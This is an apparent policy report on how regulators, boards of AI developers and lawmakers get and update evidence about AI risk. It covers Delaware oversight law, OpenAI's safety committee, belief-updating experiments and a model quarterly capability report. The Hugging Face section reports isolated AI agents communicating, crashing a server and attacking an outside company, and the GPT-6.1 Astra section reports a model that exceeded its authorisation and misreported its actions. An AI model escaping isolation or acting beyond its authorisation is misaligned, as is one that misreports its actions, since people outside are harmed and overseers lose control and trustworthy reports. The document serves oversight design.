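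Unlike many rules, SB 53 covers models that developers use only internally. But Kwon and Casper note that the state receives confidential summaries of the risks without the underlying test data, and has no independent way to verify them. New York's RAISE Act has the same weakness. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not protect whistleblowers.

Whistleblowers matter most where a developer's summary is misleading, because employees may be the only people able to say so. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that California's general whistleblower law leaves out contractors and protects only people who report violations of the law. Both limits are serious in AI, where contractors often do the safety testing and a dangerous model may break no law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 also protects people who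 tell regulators or their employer about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025) credits the law with requiring employers to tell staff about their rights, since the protection would be of little use if staff didn't know about it. But SB 53's new protections are for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found evidence of such a danger would have to rely on the older law.

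The bank supervisor has none of these powers over a foreign developer, but it can still ask for a signed list of every safeguard test run since the model was built, with dates, versions and results, including tests the developer considers faulty. The developer might have good reasons to keep its methods confidential, but if it won't even say how many tests there were, the supervisor should treat the presentation as one favourable result out of an unknown number and reduce its 75%.

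## Getting overseers to change a belief when the evidence changes

Suppose the developer sends the bank supervisor a full list of its safeguard tests, and testers got past the safeguards in four of nine attempts. The supervisor was 75% sure that the safeguards would hold and should now be less sure. That may not happen, because people often misread evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Experiments on real officials have produced conflicting results about how serious this problem is.

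### Four biases in AI oversight

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) lists several biases that distort judgements of risk. The paper is about industrial safety, but at least four of these biases probably have counterparts in AI oversight.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to pay more attention to information that supports what one already believes. Someone who already thought the Claude Mythos announcement was publicity could take Aisle's results with older models as proof and overlook the more worrying implication that those models were already dangerous.

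Under the *availability heuristic*, people think an event is likely if examples come to mind easily, so their estimates tend to follow the news. This may be why President Trump's June 2026 order, which officials drafted in the weeks after Mythos made headlines, covers hacking but not biological weapons.

People also tend to dismiss an event if they can't think of a way it could happen. The Slovenian text of the EU's AI Act exempted general-purpose AI, and its drafters apparently didn't imagine millions of people using such AI directly.

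*Defensive avoidance* means playing down a warning because it is stressful or conflicts with a pressing goal. Commonwealth Bank of Australia may have played down its overtime bill in this way when it decided that a voice bot could replace 45 staff.

These labels are easy to apply afterwards, and each decision has other possible explanations. For example, the White House may have known more about hacking than about biology.

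Leveson recommends following a structured procedure, considering the worst case, and asking whether an assumption could fail instead of how likely it is to fail. For AI, nearly every recorded belief could fail. That is acceptable when deciding which beliefs to keep checking, since checking takes fairly little effort, but an overseer who can act on only one of them still needs to know how likely each one is to fail.

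### Danish councillors and Brazilian mayors

In November 2014 researchers sent a survey to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 replied. The councillors said whether they preferred public or private provision of public services. Later they saw invented user satisfaction figures for two suppliers and had to say which supplier did better. One version was about schools and another about road maintenance. In the school version, councillors had to work out the percentages themselves, which were 84% and 75%, so only one answer was right. When the suppliers had neutral names, such as "school A", about three-quarters of the councillors got it right, whatever their politics.

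When the researchers labelled the suppliers public and private, the councillors' politics made a large difference to their answers. Depending on the version, an estimated 84% to 98% of those whose views the figures supported most strongly answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures contradicted most strongly.

More evidence didn't help in a further test, where councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures about rehabilitation centres, all favouring the same centre. When the private centre was better, councillors who liked that answer became more likely to find it as the number of sets increased, while the others hardly changed. The gap between the two camps grew from 28 percentage points with one set to 50 with five. Adding appendices may therefore do little to persuade a sceptical director.

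*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a much more encouraging result. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% came. They heard how much such letters had increased payment elsewhere, saw a sample letter and took home a short summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the share of towns using reminders by about 10 percentage points, from 32%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points.

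In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials to estimate the effect of a programme for young children, then showed some of them a real study. About a quarter of those who saw a study didn't change their estimate. On average, though, officials moved their estimates towards the study's result, and there was no sign of confirmation bias.

### How far a belief should move

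Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people's reactions with what a perfectly rational person would do. If the old belief and the new result both have bell-shaped uncertainty, the rational rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of the two variances. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Suppose an official thinks 20% of novices with an AI model could get into a mock payment system, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a trial finds 50%, also with a standard deviation of 10. Then k is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5, and the new estimate should be 35%. If the trial was small and its standard deviation was 20 points, k is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and the estimate should rise only to 26%.

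The experiment involved 378 people, mostly at events or offices of two development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. They assigned probabilities to the possible effects of school programmes, saw new results, and then assigned probabilities again. They changed their estimates more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse. They also seemed to pay too little attention to how uncertain a result was, though the evidence for this is weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a typical participant would think a programme about 9% more effective than the evidence justified, and would give a range for its effect that was 31% too narrow. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but began with higher and more confident estimates. They were not significantly more biased in how they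 updated.

Which AI results count as good news depends on the overseer's job. A board that has bought an AI assistant hopes for a high score, while a safety regulator may hope for a low one. If both learn more from good news than from bad news, the board will come to overestimate AI and the regulator to underestimate it, even if they see the same results.

### Why the results conflict

The Danish and Brazilian experiments differ most obviously in how political their subjects were. The Danish researchers deliberately chose a dispute between left and right, while reminder letters are not obviously partisan. The letters were also cheap and easy to send, so a mayor who came to believe they worked had little reason not to use them. The mayors heard a simple finding explained aloud, while the councillors had to work out percentages. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since most councillors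 got the percentages right when the names were neutral, but it may make it easier for people to stop at an answer they like. No single experiment has varied all three conditions, so their relative importance is unknown.

Political conditions for changing beliefs about AI still looked fairly favourable in early 2026. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and described AI as not yet strongly polarising. The cost of acting on a corrected belief is a bigger obstacle, because it may mean delaying a product or rehiring staff.

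### Experiments on beliefs about AI

Recent experiments on beliefs about AI have mostly studied managers, workers and the public, so applying their results to boards and regulators takes some guesswork. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant average effect on their plans to adopt AI, but one about AI replacing workers made them much less willing to adopt or recommend it. About two-thirds of those who saw the video about replacing workers scored below the control group's average.

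Bad news had more effect than good news in this study, the opposite of what Vivalt and Coville found. A likely reason is that over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, so they learned little from the productivity video. The video did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to recommend AI. Anyone preparing a briefing should therefore find out what the audience already believes.

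Information about AI can also change people's views on whether governments should use it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human or an algorithmic manager. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use* (2026) reports that having an algorithm as a boss affected the workers' job satisfaction and performance but not their views on government use of AI. Reading expert commentary did change those views, even when it contradicted their earlier opinions.

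People sometimes change a belief without changing what they do or support. In a survey of 2,440 American adults, some people read a forecast that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts increased concern about unemployment but not support for any policy. ScienceBlog reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one, perhaps because people found the nearer date hard to believe. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with 377 people, information about an AI adviser's accuracy gave participants a somewhat better idea of how often it was right but made little difference to how they used its advice.

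### Exponential growth

Beliefs about the speed of AI progress are especially hard to correct, because people are bad at extrapolating exponential growth. In an experiment published in 1975 by the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria, two-thirds of participants gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help. But in March 2020, when Americans tended to think coronavirus cases were growing in a straight line, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that warning people about this mistake raised their estimates and their support for social distancing.

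Having been wrong before may not be enough to make overseers change a belief either. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), skilled forecasters greatly underestimated progress on two AI tests in a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, and forecasts in the follow-up contest were also too low. Expecting linear progress is only one possible cause of these errors.

Some researchers also question whether AI progress is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. METR's November results suggest otherwise. But the paper's main aim was to show how fragile such forecasts are, and that warning still applies.

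Overseers can also overcorrect. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that people expect linear change, then extrapolates a seven-month doubling of AI time horizons to an AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". It adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. An official who remembers only the 5,000 has replaced an underestimate with a number that has no clear meaning, because a longer time horizon is not a proportional gain in ability. It is safer to show overseers what AI could do by the next review if growth is fast and if it is slow.

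### Techniques to try

The table applies six techniques to the bank supervisor, using an invented trial in which 20 novices try to break into a mock payment system.

| Technique | Example | Evidence that it improves updating |
|---|---|---|
| Give sample sizes in plain words | "Six of the 20 novices got in" | Tested, with some success |
| Train officials to judge evidence | A short course before the yearly review | Tested on officials, with some success |
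| Demonstrate on the overseer's own task | The mock system copies one the supervisor actually oversees | Indirect and mixed |
| Assign someone to argue the contrary | One official makes the case that 75% is too high | Indirect and mixed |
| Ask for a prediction first | Each official writes down how many novices will get in | Plausible only |
| Agree beforehand what would change the decision | "If five or more get in, we will require new tests of banks" | Plausible only |

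Vivalt and Coville found that people accounted better for a result's precision when they saw the sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval. Training seems to help too. VoxDev's *Training policymakers in econometrics* reports that econometrics training made deputy ministers in Pakistan more responsive to evidence about cause and effect.

Officials could be asked for a prediction because one who has written "two" can't easily claim afterwards to have expected six. The experiments in Brazil and at the development banks collected predictions only to measure how much people changed their beliefs, so they can't show whether making a prediction helped.

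Agreeing on a threshold beforehand should make defensive avoidance harder, because people argue about it before anyone knows whom the result will inconvenience. The nearest evidence comes from Ethiopia, where incentives to gather evidence before making decisions reduced errors in officials' beliefs, according to Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019). The agreement also needs to name who will update the belief record. Leveson describes how tests disproved an assumption about the space shuttle's seals years before the *Challenger* disaster, but nobody entered the correction in the database at the centre where the launch decision was made.

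The evidence on whether argument helps people update their beliefs is harder to interpret. Vivalt and Coville cite an earlier study in which organised discussion improved how development staff used evidence. But when Christensen and Moynihan required Danish voters and local politicians to justify their reading of policy information, only the voters became less biased. Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians get used to defending a position whatever the evidence. If so, an assigned critic may have more effect on a regulator's staff than on a minister. Neither study tested an assigned critic, though, and people may find it easy to ignore a critic who is only playing a part.

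### When a demonstration misleads

Officials seem to give extra weight to local evidence. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that policymakers would accept a programme with an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it, and 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from their own country. A test on the supervisor's own kind of payment system may therefore persuade its officials more than a better-known test of something else.

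Personal experience of AI is a less reliable way to change beliefs about its dangers. Working for an algorithm didn't change what the workers in Margalit and Raviv's study thought about government use of AI. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 British adults. Those who used generative AI became more positive about it but felt no more at risk from it. The models were much weaker than today's, but a board could easily leave a hands-on session just as impressed and no better informed about the risks.

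A vivid demonstration can also lead overseers to overestimate an AI. An AI that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83), so a presenter who shows the best of five runs can usually show a success. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people tend to expect an AI to make the choices they would make themselves. A director who watches an AI handle one insurance claim sensibly may therefore assume that it would share the director's judgement on the next one.

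One genuine success disproves the belief that AI can't do something, but it is very weak evidence of how often AI can do it. A single novice who breaks into a system with AI's help may settle the supervisor's question about unskilled attackers, but a board that wants to replace its claims staff with AI also needs to know how often the AI fails.

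## Getting the board of an AI developer the information it needs

Techniques for changing beliefs don't help overseers who never receive the evidence. The directors of an AI developer should be able to get it more easily than a bank supervisor can, because they have authority over the company's staff, test results and unreleased models. But most directors are part-time and learn about the company's AI mainly from the executives they are supposed to supervise.

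### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, and OpenAI's operating company are all incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. One of these is the duty of oversight, which goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had to pay about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the referral payments. The judge thought the directors would probably have won, but explained that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that important information reaches them. They can break this duty by setting up no reporting system, or by setting one up and knowingly ignoring its warnings.

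*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019), the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no procedure for bringing concerns to directors. Managers saw warning signs before the outbreak but never told the board. Blue Bell pointed to its compliance with food regulations, but the court held that nominal compliance didn't show that the directors themselves monitored food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

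Two years later a lower Delaware court reached a similar conclusion about Boeing, whose 737 Max aircraft had crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that shareholders had made a sufficient case on both kinds of breach. They alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two.

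These rulings only allowed the lawsuits to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, and neither case ended in a verdict against a director. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. A shareholder has to show bad faith to win, so directors who honestly tried to oversee a risk but did it badly are usually not liable. The Boeing judge acknowledged that such a claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" to win on, according to Mondaq (2021).

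The law therefore requires a reporting system to exist, but hardly requires it to work well. Blue Bell won in the lower court because the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining about how effective the company's controls were. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* because the board itself had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board could probably meet the standard with a committee responsible for dangerous capabilities, a regular place on the agenda, a procedure for urgent news, and minutes. The minutes matter because the judge in the Boeing case was willing to infer that if the company's records didn't show something in the directors' favour, it did not exist (Weil, *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*, 2021).

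The Boeing court dismissed the claims against the company's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. But in a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that executives, like directors, must watch for warning signs, and that they must report them upwards.

Applying these cases to AI takes some extrapolation. Food and aircraft safety are heavily regulated, and Delaware judges are more willing to fault directors for ignoring legal violations than for taking business risks. Few laws limit the capabilities an AI model may have, so a court might treat a risky release as a business decision. In addition, shareholders sue over harm to the company, so they might have little reason to sue if an AI model mostly harmed other people.

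### Which reports, and how soon

OpenAI has published more about its board's rights than most developers have, largely because it needed two states' consent to restructure. It began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the change in return for a list of commitments.

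OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a group of directors who oversee how the company develops and releases models. In its September 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, reports on monitoring after release, and regular contact with safety staff. It also promised the full board periodic briefings. The Decoder reported that senior management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases.

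The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gave the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, the right to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything regularly shared with that board, and anything else shared with it about AI safety. This prevents executives from withholding from Kolter what they tell the company's directors, but it doesn't help if they tell neither, which was the problem at Blue Bell. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 made the same complaint, and one of them later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

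A clause about resources in the same agreement gives the nonprofit a stronger right. The company must give the nonprofit free access to staff, AI models and advanced research that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. A committee member could presumably use this clause to ask an engineer for raw test results without going through the chief executive. The clause doesn't set a deadline for providing them.

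The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that the lack of a deadline could matter a great deal. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, reconstructs what happened inside OpenAI before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that should have been isolated begin communicating on an improvised message board; a team notices them that month |
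| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a test of the agents' hacking ability, and advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI, having repaired the server, resumes the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has been attacked |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. The company has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

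A quarterly report sent at the end of June could have mentioned the message board, but probably would not have, because the staff who saw it didn't realise how important it was. Telling staff to report anything serious would have failed for the same reason. A better rule would require them to report a specific event that anyone can recognise, such as "isolated agents have communicated with each other", to the committee within a day, whatever they think it means. Directors would get some false alarms, but they would also have had nine weeks, from 12 May to Hugging Face's disclosure, to ask why the agents were still running.

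### What makes a safety committee more than a name

OpenAI's committee has become more independent since its creation. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee at first included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board. By September 2024, Altman had left, and the committee and the full board could together delay a release. Under the 2025 terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

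Kolter testified in a court case in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that there had been no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee's power is real and that it has used it, although the public doesn't know which models were involved or why.

The committee's independence is harder to judge. When Not For Private Gain published its update, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, so all the other committee members also helped to run the business whose releases they might have to stop. The two newest directors at the time each ran a company that is an OpenAI customer.

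Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, must serve only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who joined the committee and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. He seems to be the second such director. California's version calls for one "current" director besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which, read strictly, might mean someone already on that board in 2025.

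The committee's biggest weakness is probably its lack of staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The people who build the models can reasonably run the safety research, but if the committee has nobody of its own to check it, it has to accept the company's account or spend its members' few hours redoing the work.

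The nonprofit should be able to afford a staff of ten. Its stake in the company was worth nearly $200 billion in September, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion on its charitable work within a year. A staff costing $5 million would add at most half of one percent to that spending.

| Commitment from 2025 | What is publicly known about it |
|---|---|
| The committee can halt a release | It had formally requested two delays by May 2026 |
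| The committee can approve or reject company actions on safety and security | OpenAI has not published the contract or defined "safety and security" |
| The chair may attend company board meetings | Nothing about what Kolter has seen there |
| The company provides staff and resources | No known staff for oversight |
| A second director serves only the nonprofit | Christiano's appointment appears to meet this |

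A board committee can also have a veto and still rarely be asked to decide anything. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and the board committee "provides oversight of these decisions". If the committee hears only the final decision, it may not learn that the advisers recommended stricter safeguards, so it should receive their recommendation when the executives do.

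Directors also need to know who inside the company does the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded in July the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists. A director should be able to settle such a question by asking which people are responsible for each test, and whether any test has been left with no one responsible since the last meeting.

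### Advisers who work for the board

Many directors admit they lack AI skills, so a board may need someone to read the evaluations for it. Delaware law encourages this by protecting directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, but this doesn't guarantee that the expert is independent of management.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, says the company "may" seek outside experts' opinions, which can help its Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. An expert hired this way can be very useful to the company, but management chooses the question, receives the answer and decides whether to hire the expert again. The committee may never see an earlier draft that criticised the company more sharply.

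The committee should choose the board's adviser, who should be paid from a budget that executives can't cut and be free to talk to directors without an executive present. With a fixed term of about two years and no renewal, the adviser wouldn't need to please anyone to be reappointed. Other conflicts of interest would remain, because few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer, own shares in one or may want a job there. The committee can ask for a list of these interests, but if it insists on someone with none, it may end up with someone who can't evaluate the models.

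Access to unreleased models matters at least as much as pay. The adviser needs the company's strongest internal model, a version of it that doesn't refuse requests, and the full records of failed tests. The California terms give the nonprofit access to "artificial intelligence models" and "advanced research", which seem to cover these, but the terms don't mention unreleased models by name. This is worth settling before a launch is disputed.

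The OpenAI Foundation made Christiano a director, which gives him a vote that an adviser wouldn't have. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he knows how the company works, though some critics may think this makes him less independent. He also remains a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government will therefore get less help from him while he serves on OpenAI's committee. Even with his expertise, one part-time director can't repeat a company's tests, and his colleagues may stop asking their own questions because they assume he has checked everything.

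### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorisation and whether it reported its actions accurately.

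NPR attributes the decision to OpenAI and the concerns to its researchers, without mentioning the board or the safety committee. The committee may have demanded the delay, approved a proposal from management, or heard about a decision already made. Kolter's testimony doesn't settle which, because he gave it in May. The public record therefore doesn't show what any director saw before the announcement.

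The company made the cautious choice, so the outcome may well have been the same in this case. But because executives already wanted to delay, we can learn very little from it about whether directors would hear of a problem that executives wanted to ignore. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November was a better test. Before that launch, directors could have asked for the new model's results on the same two evaluations, and asked whether anyone had changed the evaluations or the pass mark since September.

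They could also have asked when OpenAI had set the standard. Not For Private Gain points out that the company had already classed Astra as having "critical" hacking ability, its highest level, before writing down what safeguards such a model needs. In August OpenAI said it would update its policy. If executives set the standard after seeing the results, they can fit it to the decision they want, even if they decide correctly the first time.

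OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it announced the delay. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), though it describes full safety cases as a long-term aim. A committee could ask for such a document before each run. It would be easier to question than a general briefing because it has to connect each claim to evidence.

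### Other developers

Anthropic's arrangement works mainly through appointments. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors, which gives directors a reason to listen to people with no financial stake. But the trust's powers, as Anthropic has described them, include notice of certain major corporate actions, which is much less than a right to see test results. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

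Anthropic's safety policy supplied some of the missing information. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to deploy a model with new dangerous abilities, but had to show the board and the trust the underlying report before deploying it. That gave the directors time to object but no formal veto. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies more on regular published risk reports. Its directors should also see whatever the company removes from those reports before publication.

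Much less is public about what other boards are told. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and self-driving cars. Under Google's safety framework, worrying test results go to councils of Google staff. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who oppose him, so better information might not change a decision. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where the Delaware cases are not binding.

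### Summaries and too much paper

Directors have to rely on summaries, and a summary can mislead even when the full document is honest. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had earlier prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" in its documents but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. He also found that people had treated the exercise as paperwork because they already assumed the aircraft was safe.

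Sending directors the full documents does not solve the problem. Reading 400 pages at three minutes a page takes 20 hours, and a part-time director will probably read the executive summary instead. A company can also satisfy a duty to disclose bad news by putting it deep in a long document, where directors may not see it.

A short report with random checks is more likely to work. Suppose each quarterly report makes 20 factual statements, two of which are misleading. If the board's adviser picks five at random and compares them with the raw results, the chance of picking at least one of the misleading ones is

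1 − (15 × 14) / (20 × 19) = 45%

Over four reports with the same number of misleading statements, the chance rises to about 91%. The adviser may not recognise every misleading statement, so the true figures would be somewhat lower. But the authors don't know which statements the adviser will pick, so they have reason to be careful with all of them.

### A quarterly capability report

The head of capability testing should write the report and send it to directors and executives at the same time, a week before the meeting. Executives may attach comments but may not edit the report. Each figure should link to the raw results, and the minutes should record what directors asked and decided. The entries in the last column are from an invented developer.

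| Item | What it must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | What the best model in the company can do that last quarter's could not, with the date and test setup | Unreleased model, tested 3 November with full tools: 9 of 20 novices got into a mock payment system, up from 4 |
| Tests | How many staff planned, ran and abandoned, and why | Planned 31, ran 29; abandoned 2 because of faulty tools |
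| Safeguards | The latest serious attempts to get past them | Testers succeeded in 4 of 9 attempts; 2 weaknesses remain |
| Incidents | When each began, when staff noticed, and when directors heard | An agent reached an outside network: 2, 9 and 10 October |
| Internal use | How much AI does without human review | People reviewed 35% of the code AI wrote |
| Forecast | A range for next quarter, and how the last one turned out | Next quarter 10 to 15 novices; last forecast was 3 to 6 |
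| Disagreement | Unedited objections from testing staff and the board's adviser | Adviser: novices had too little time, so 9 is too low |
| Decision | Any limit the model has crossed, and what directors must decide | Limit set in June was 5 novices; committee must decide whether to stop the release |

Staff should tell the committee within a day, rather than wait for the next quarterly report, if a model crosses a limit that the board has set, if an agent gets outside its test environment, if isolated agents communicate, or if another organisation reports an attack that may have come from the company's models. In the example, the developer's staff reported the incident within a day of noticing it, but they took a week to notice it. A director who reads that line should ask why it took them so long to notice.

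## Informing lawmakers through hearings, briefings and expert forums

Lawmakers' beliefs about AI depend heavily on who comes to talk to them. Most lawmakers can't demand an AI company's test results, as one of its directors can, and they also have to vote on farming, defence and many other subjects.

| Channel | Who chooses the speakers | Who tests their claims | Public record | Do lawmakers return to the subject? |
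|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Mostly the committee's chair | Members, in short turns, and rival witnesses | Full transcript | Yes, but seldom to the same claims |
| Closed or classified briefing | Legislative leaders or the agency giving it | Members, without outside experts | Usually none | Irregularly |
| Private briefing | The company or campaign that asks for the meeting | The lawmaker, who may not know what to ask | Usually none | If the visitor keeps asking |
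| Series of forums | The organisers | Other speakers | Sometimes written statements | Depends on attendance |
| Demonstration | The presenter | Nobody, beyond what the presenter shows | If someone films it | Rarely |
| Fellow (an expert on loan to a lawmaker's office) | The office, often from a sponsor's candidates | Colleagues, informally | None | Daily, for a year or so |
| Standing advisory body | Its own staff | Outside reviewers | Published reports | Yes, for as long as it exists |

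### Who gets heard

In the US Congress, a committee's chair has the final say over who testifies, though the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) compiles the affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. A quarter were federal officials. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together supplied 17%, universities and think tanks 8.5%, and labour unions 2.3%.

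Ban and colleagues also counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts. As a share of their testimony, officials and researchers used these words most, and private citizens and religious groups used them least. This is weak evidence about whose information is better, because the gap between officials and citizens was only about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923, and a witness can sound analytical while being wrong.

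When committees hold hearings without a bill, they invite relatively more officials, researchers and individual companies. Once they have a bill, they turn to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell them who will support it. A committee that wants to find out what AI can do should therefore hold its hearing before it has a bill to defend, but should expect companies to be well represented then.

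Committee chairs can build a case through their choice of witnesses. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) describes a September 2025 House hearing on whether federal law should override state AI rules, at which all three Republican witnesses argued that it should. The witnesses listed in the U.S. House record of an earlier AI hearing include two from industry associations and an academic marked "Minority Witness". Two hearings don't establish a pattern, but a count of opinions at hearings like these would mostly reflect which party held the chair.

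### The Altman hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising current AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a quick, unofficial record of what they said.

The chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. Software had cloned it from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. The recording proved that such fakes were possible. Blumenthal then read out ChatGPT's explanation of why it had chosen the themes in the remarks, and called the apparent reasoning "pretty impressive". The explanation was much weaker evidence of how ChatGPT reasoned, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its answer.

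Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for elections, described a better test, which used a task from her own work. She and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling station in Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address. OpenAI would have had no reason to show her this failure.

The most instructive exchange was about Altman's fears. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs. Marcus told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal thanked him and moved on without asking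 what kind of harm. Marcus could correct Blumenthal's misreading only because he was testifying alongside Altman, but the subcommittee still didn't get a claim that anyone could check.

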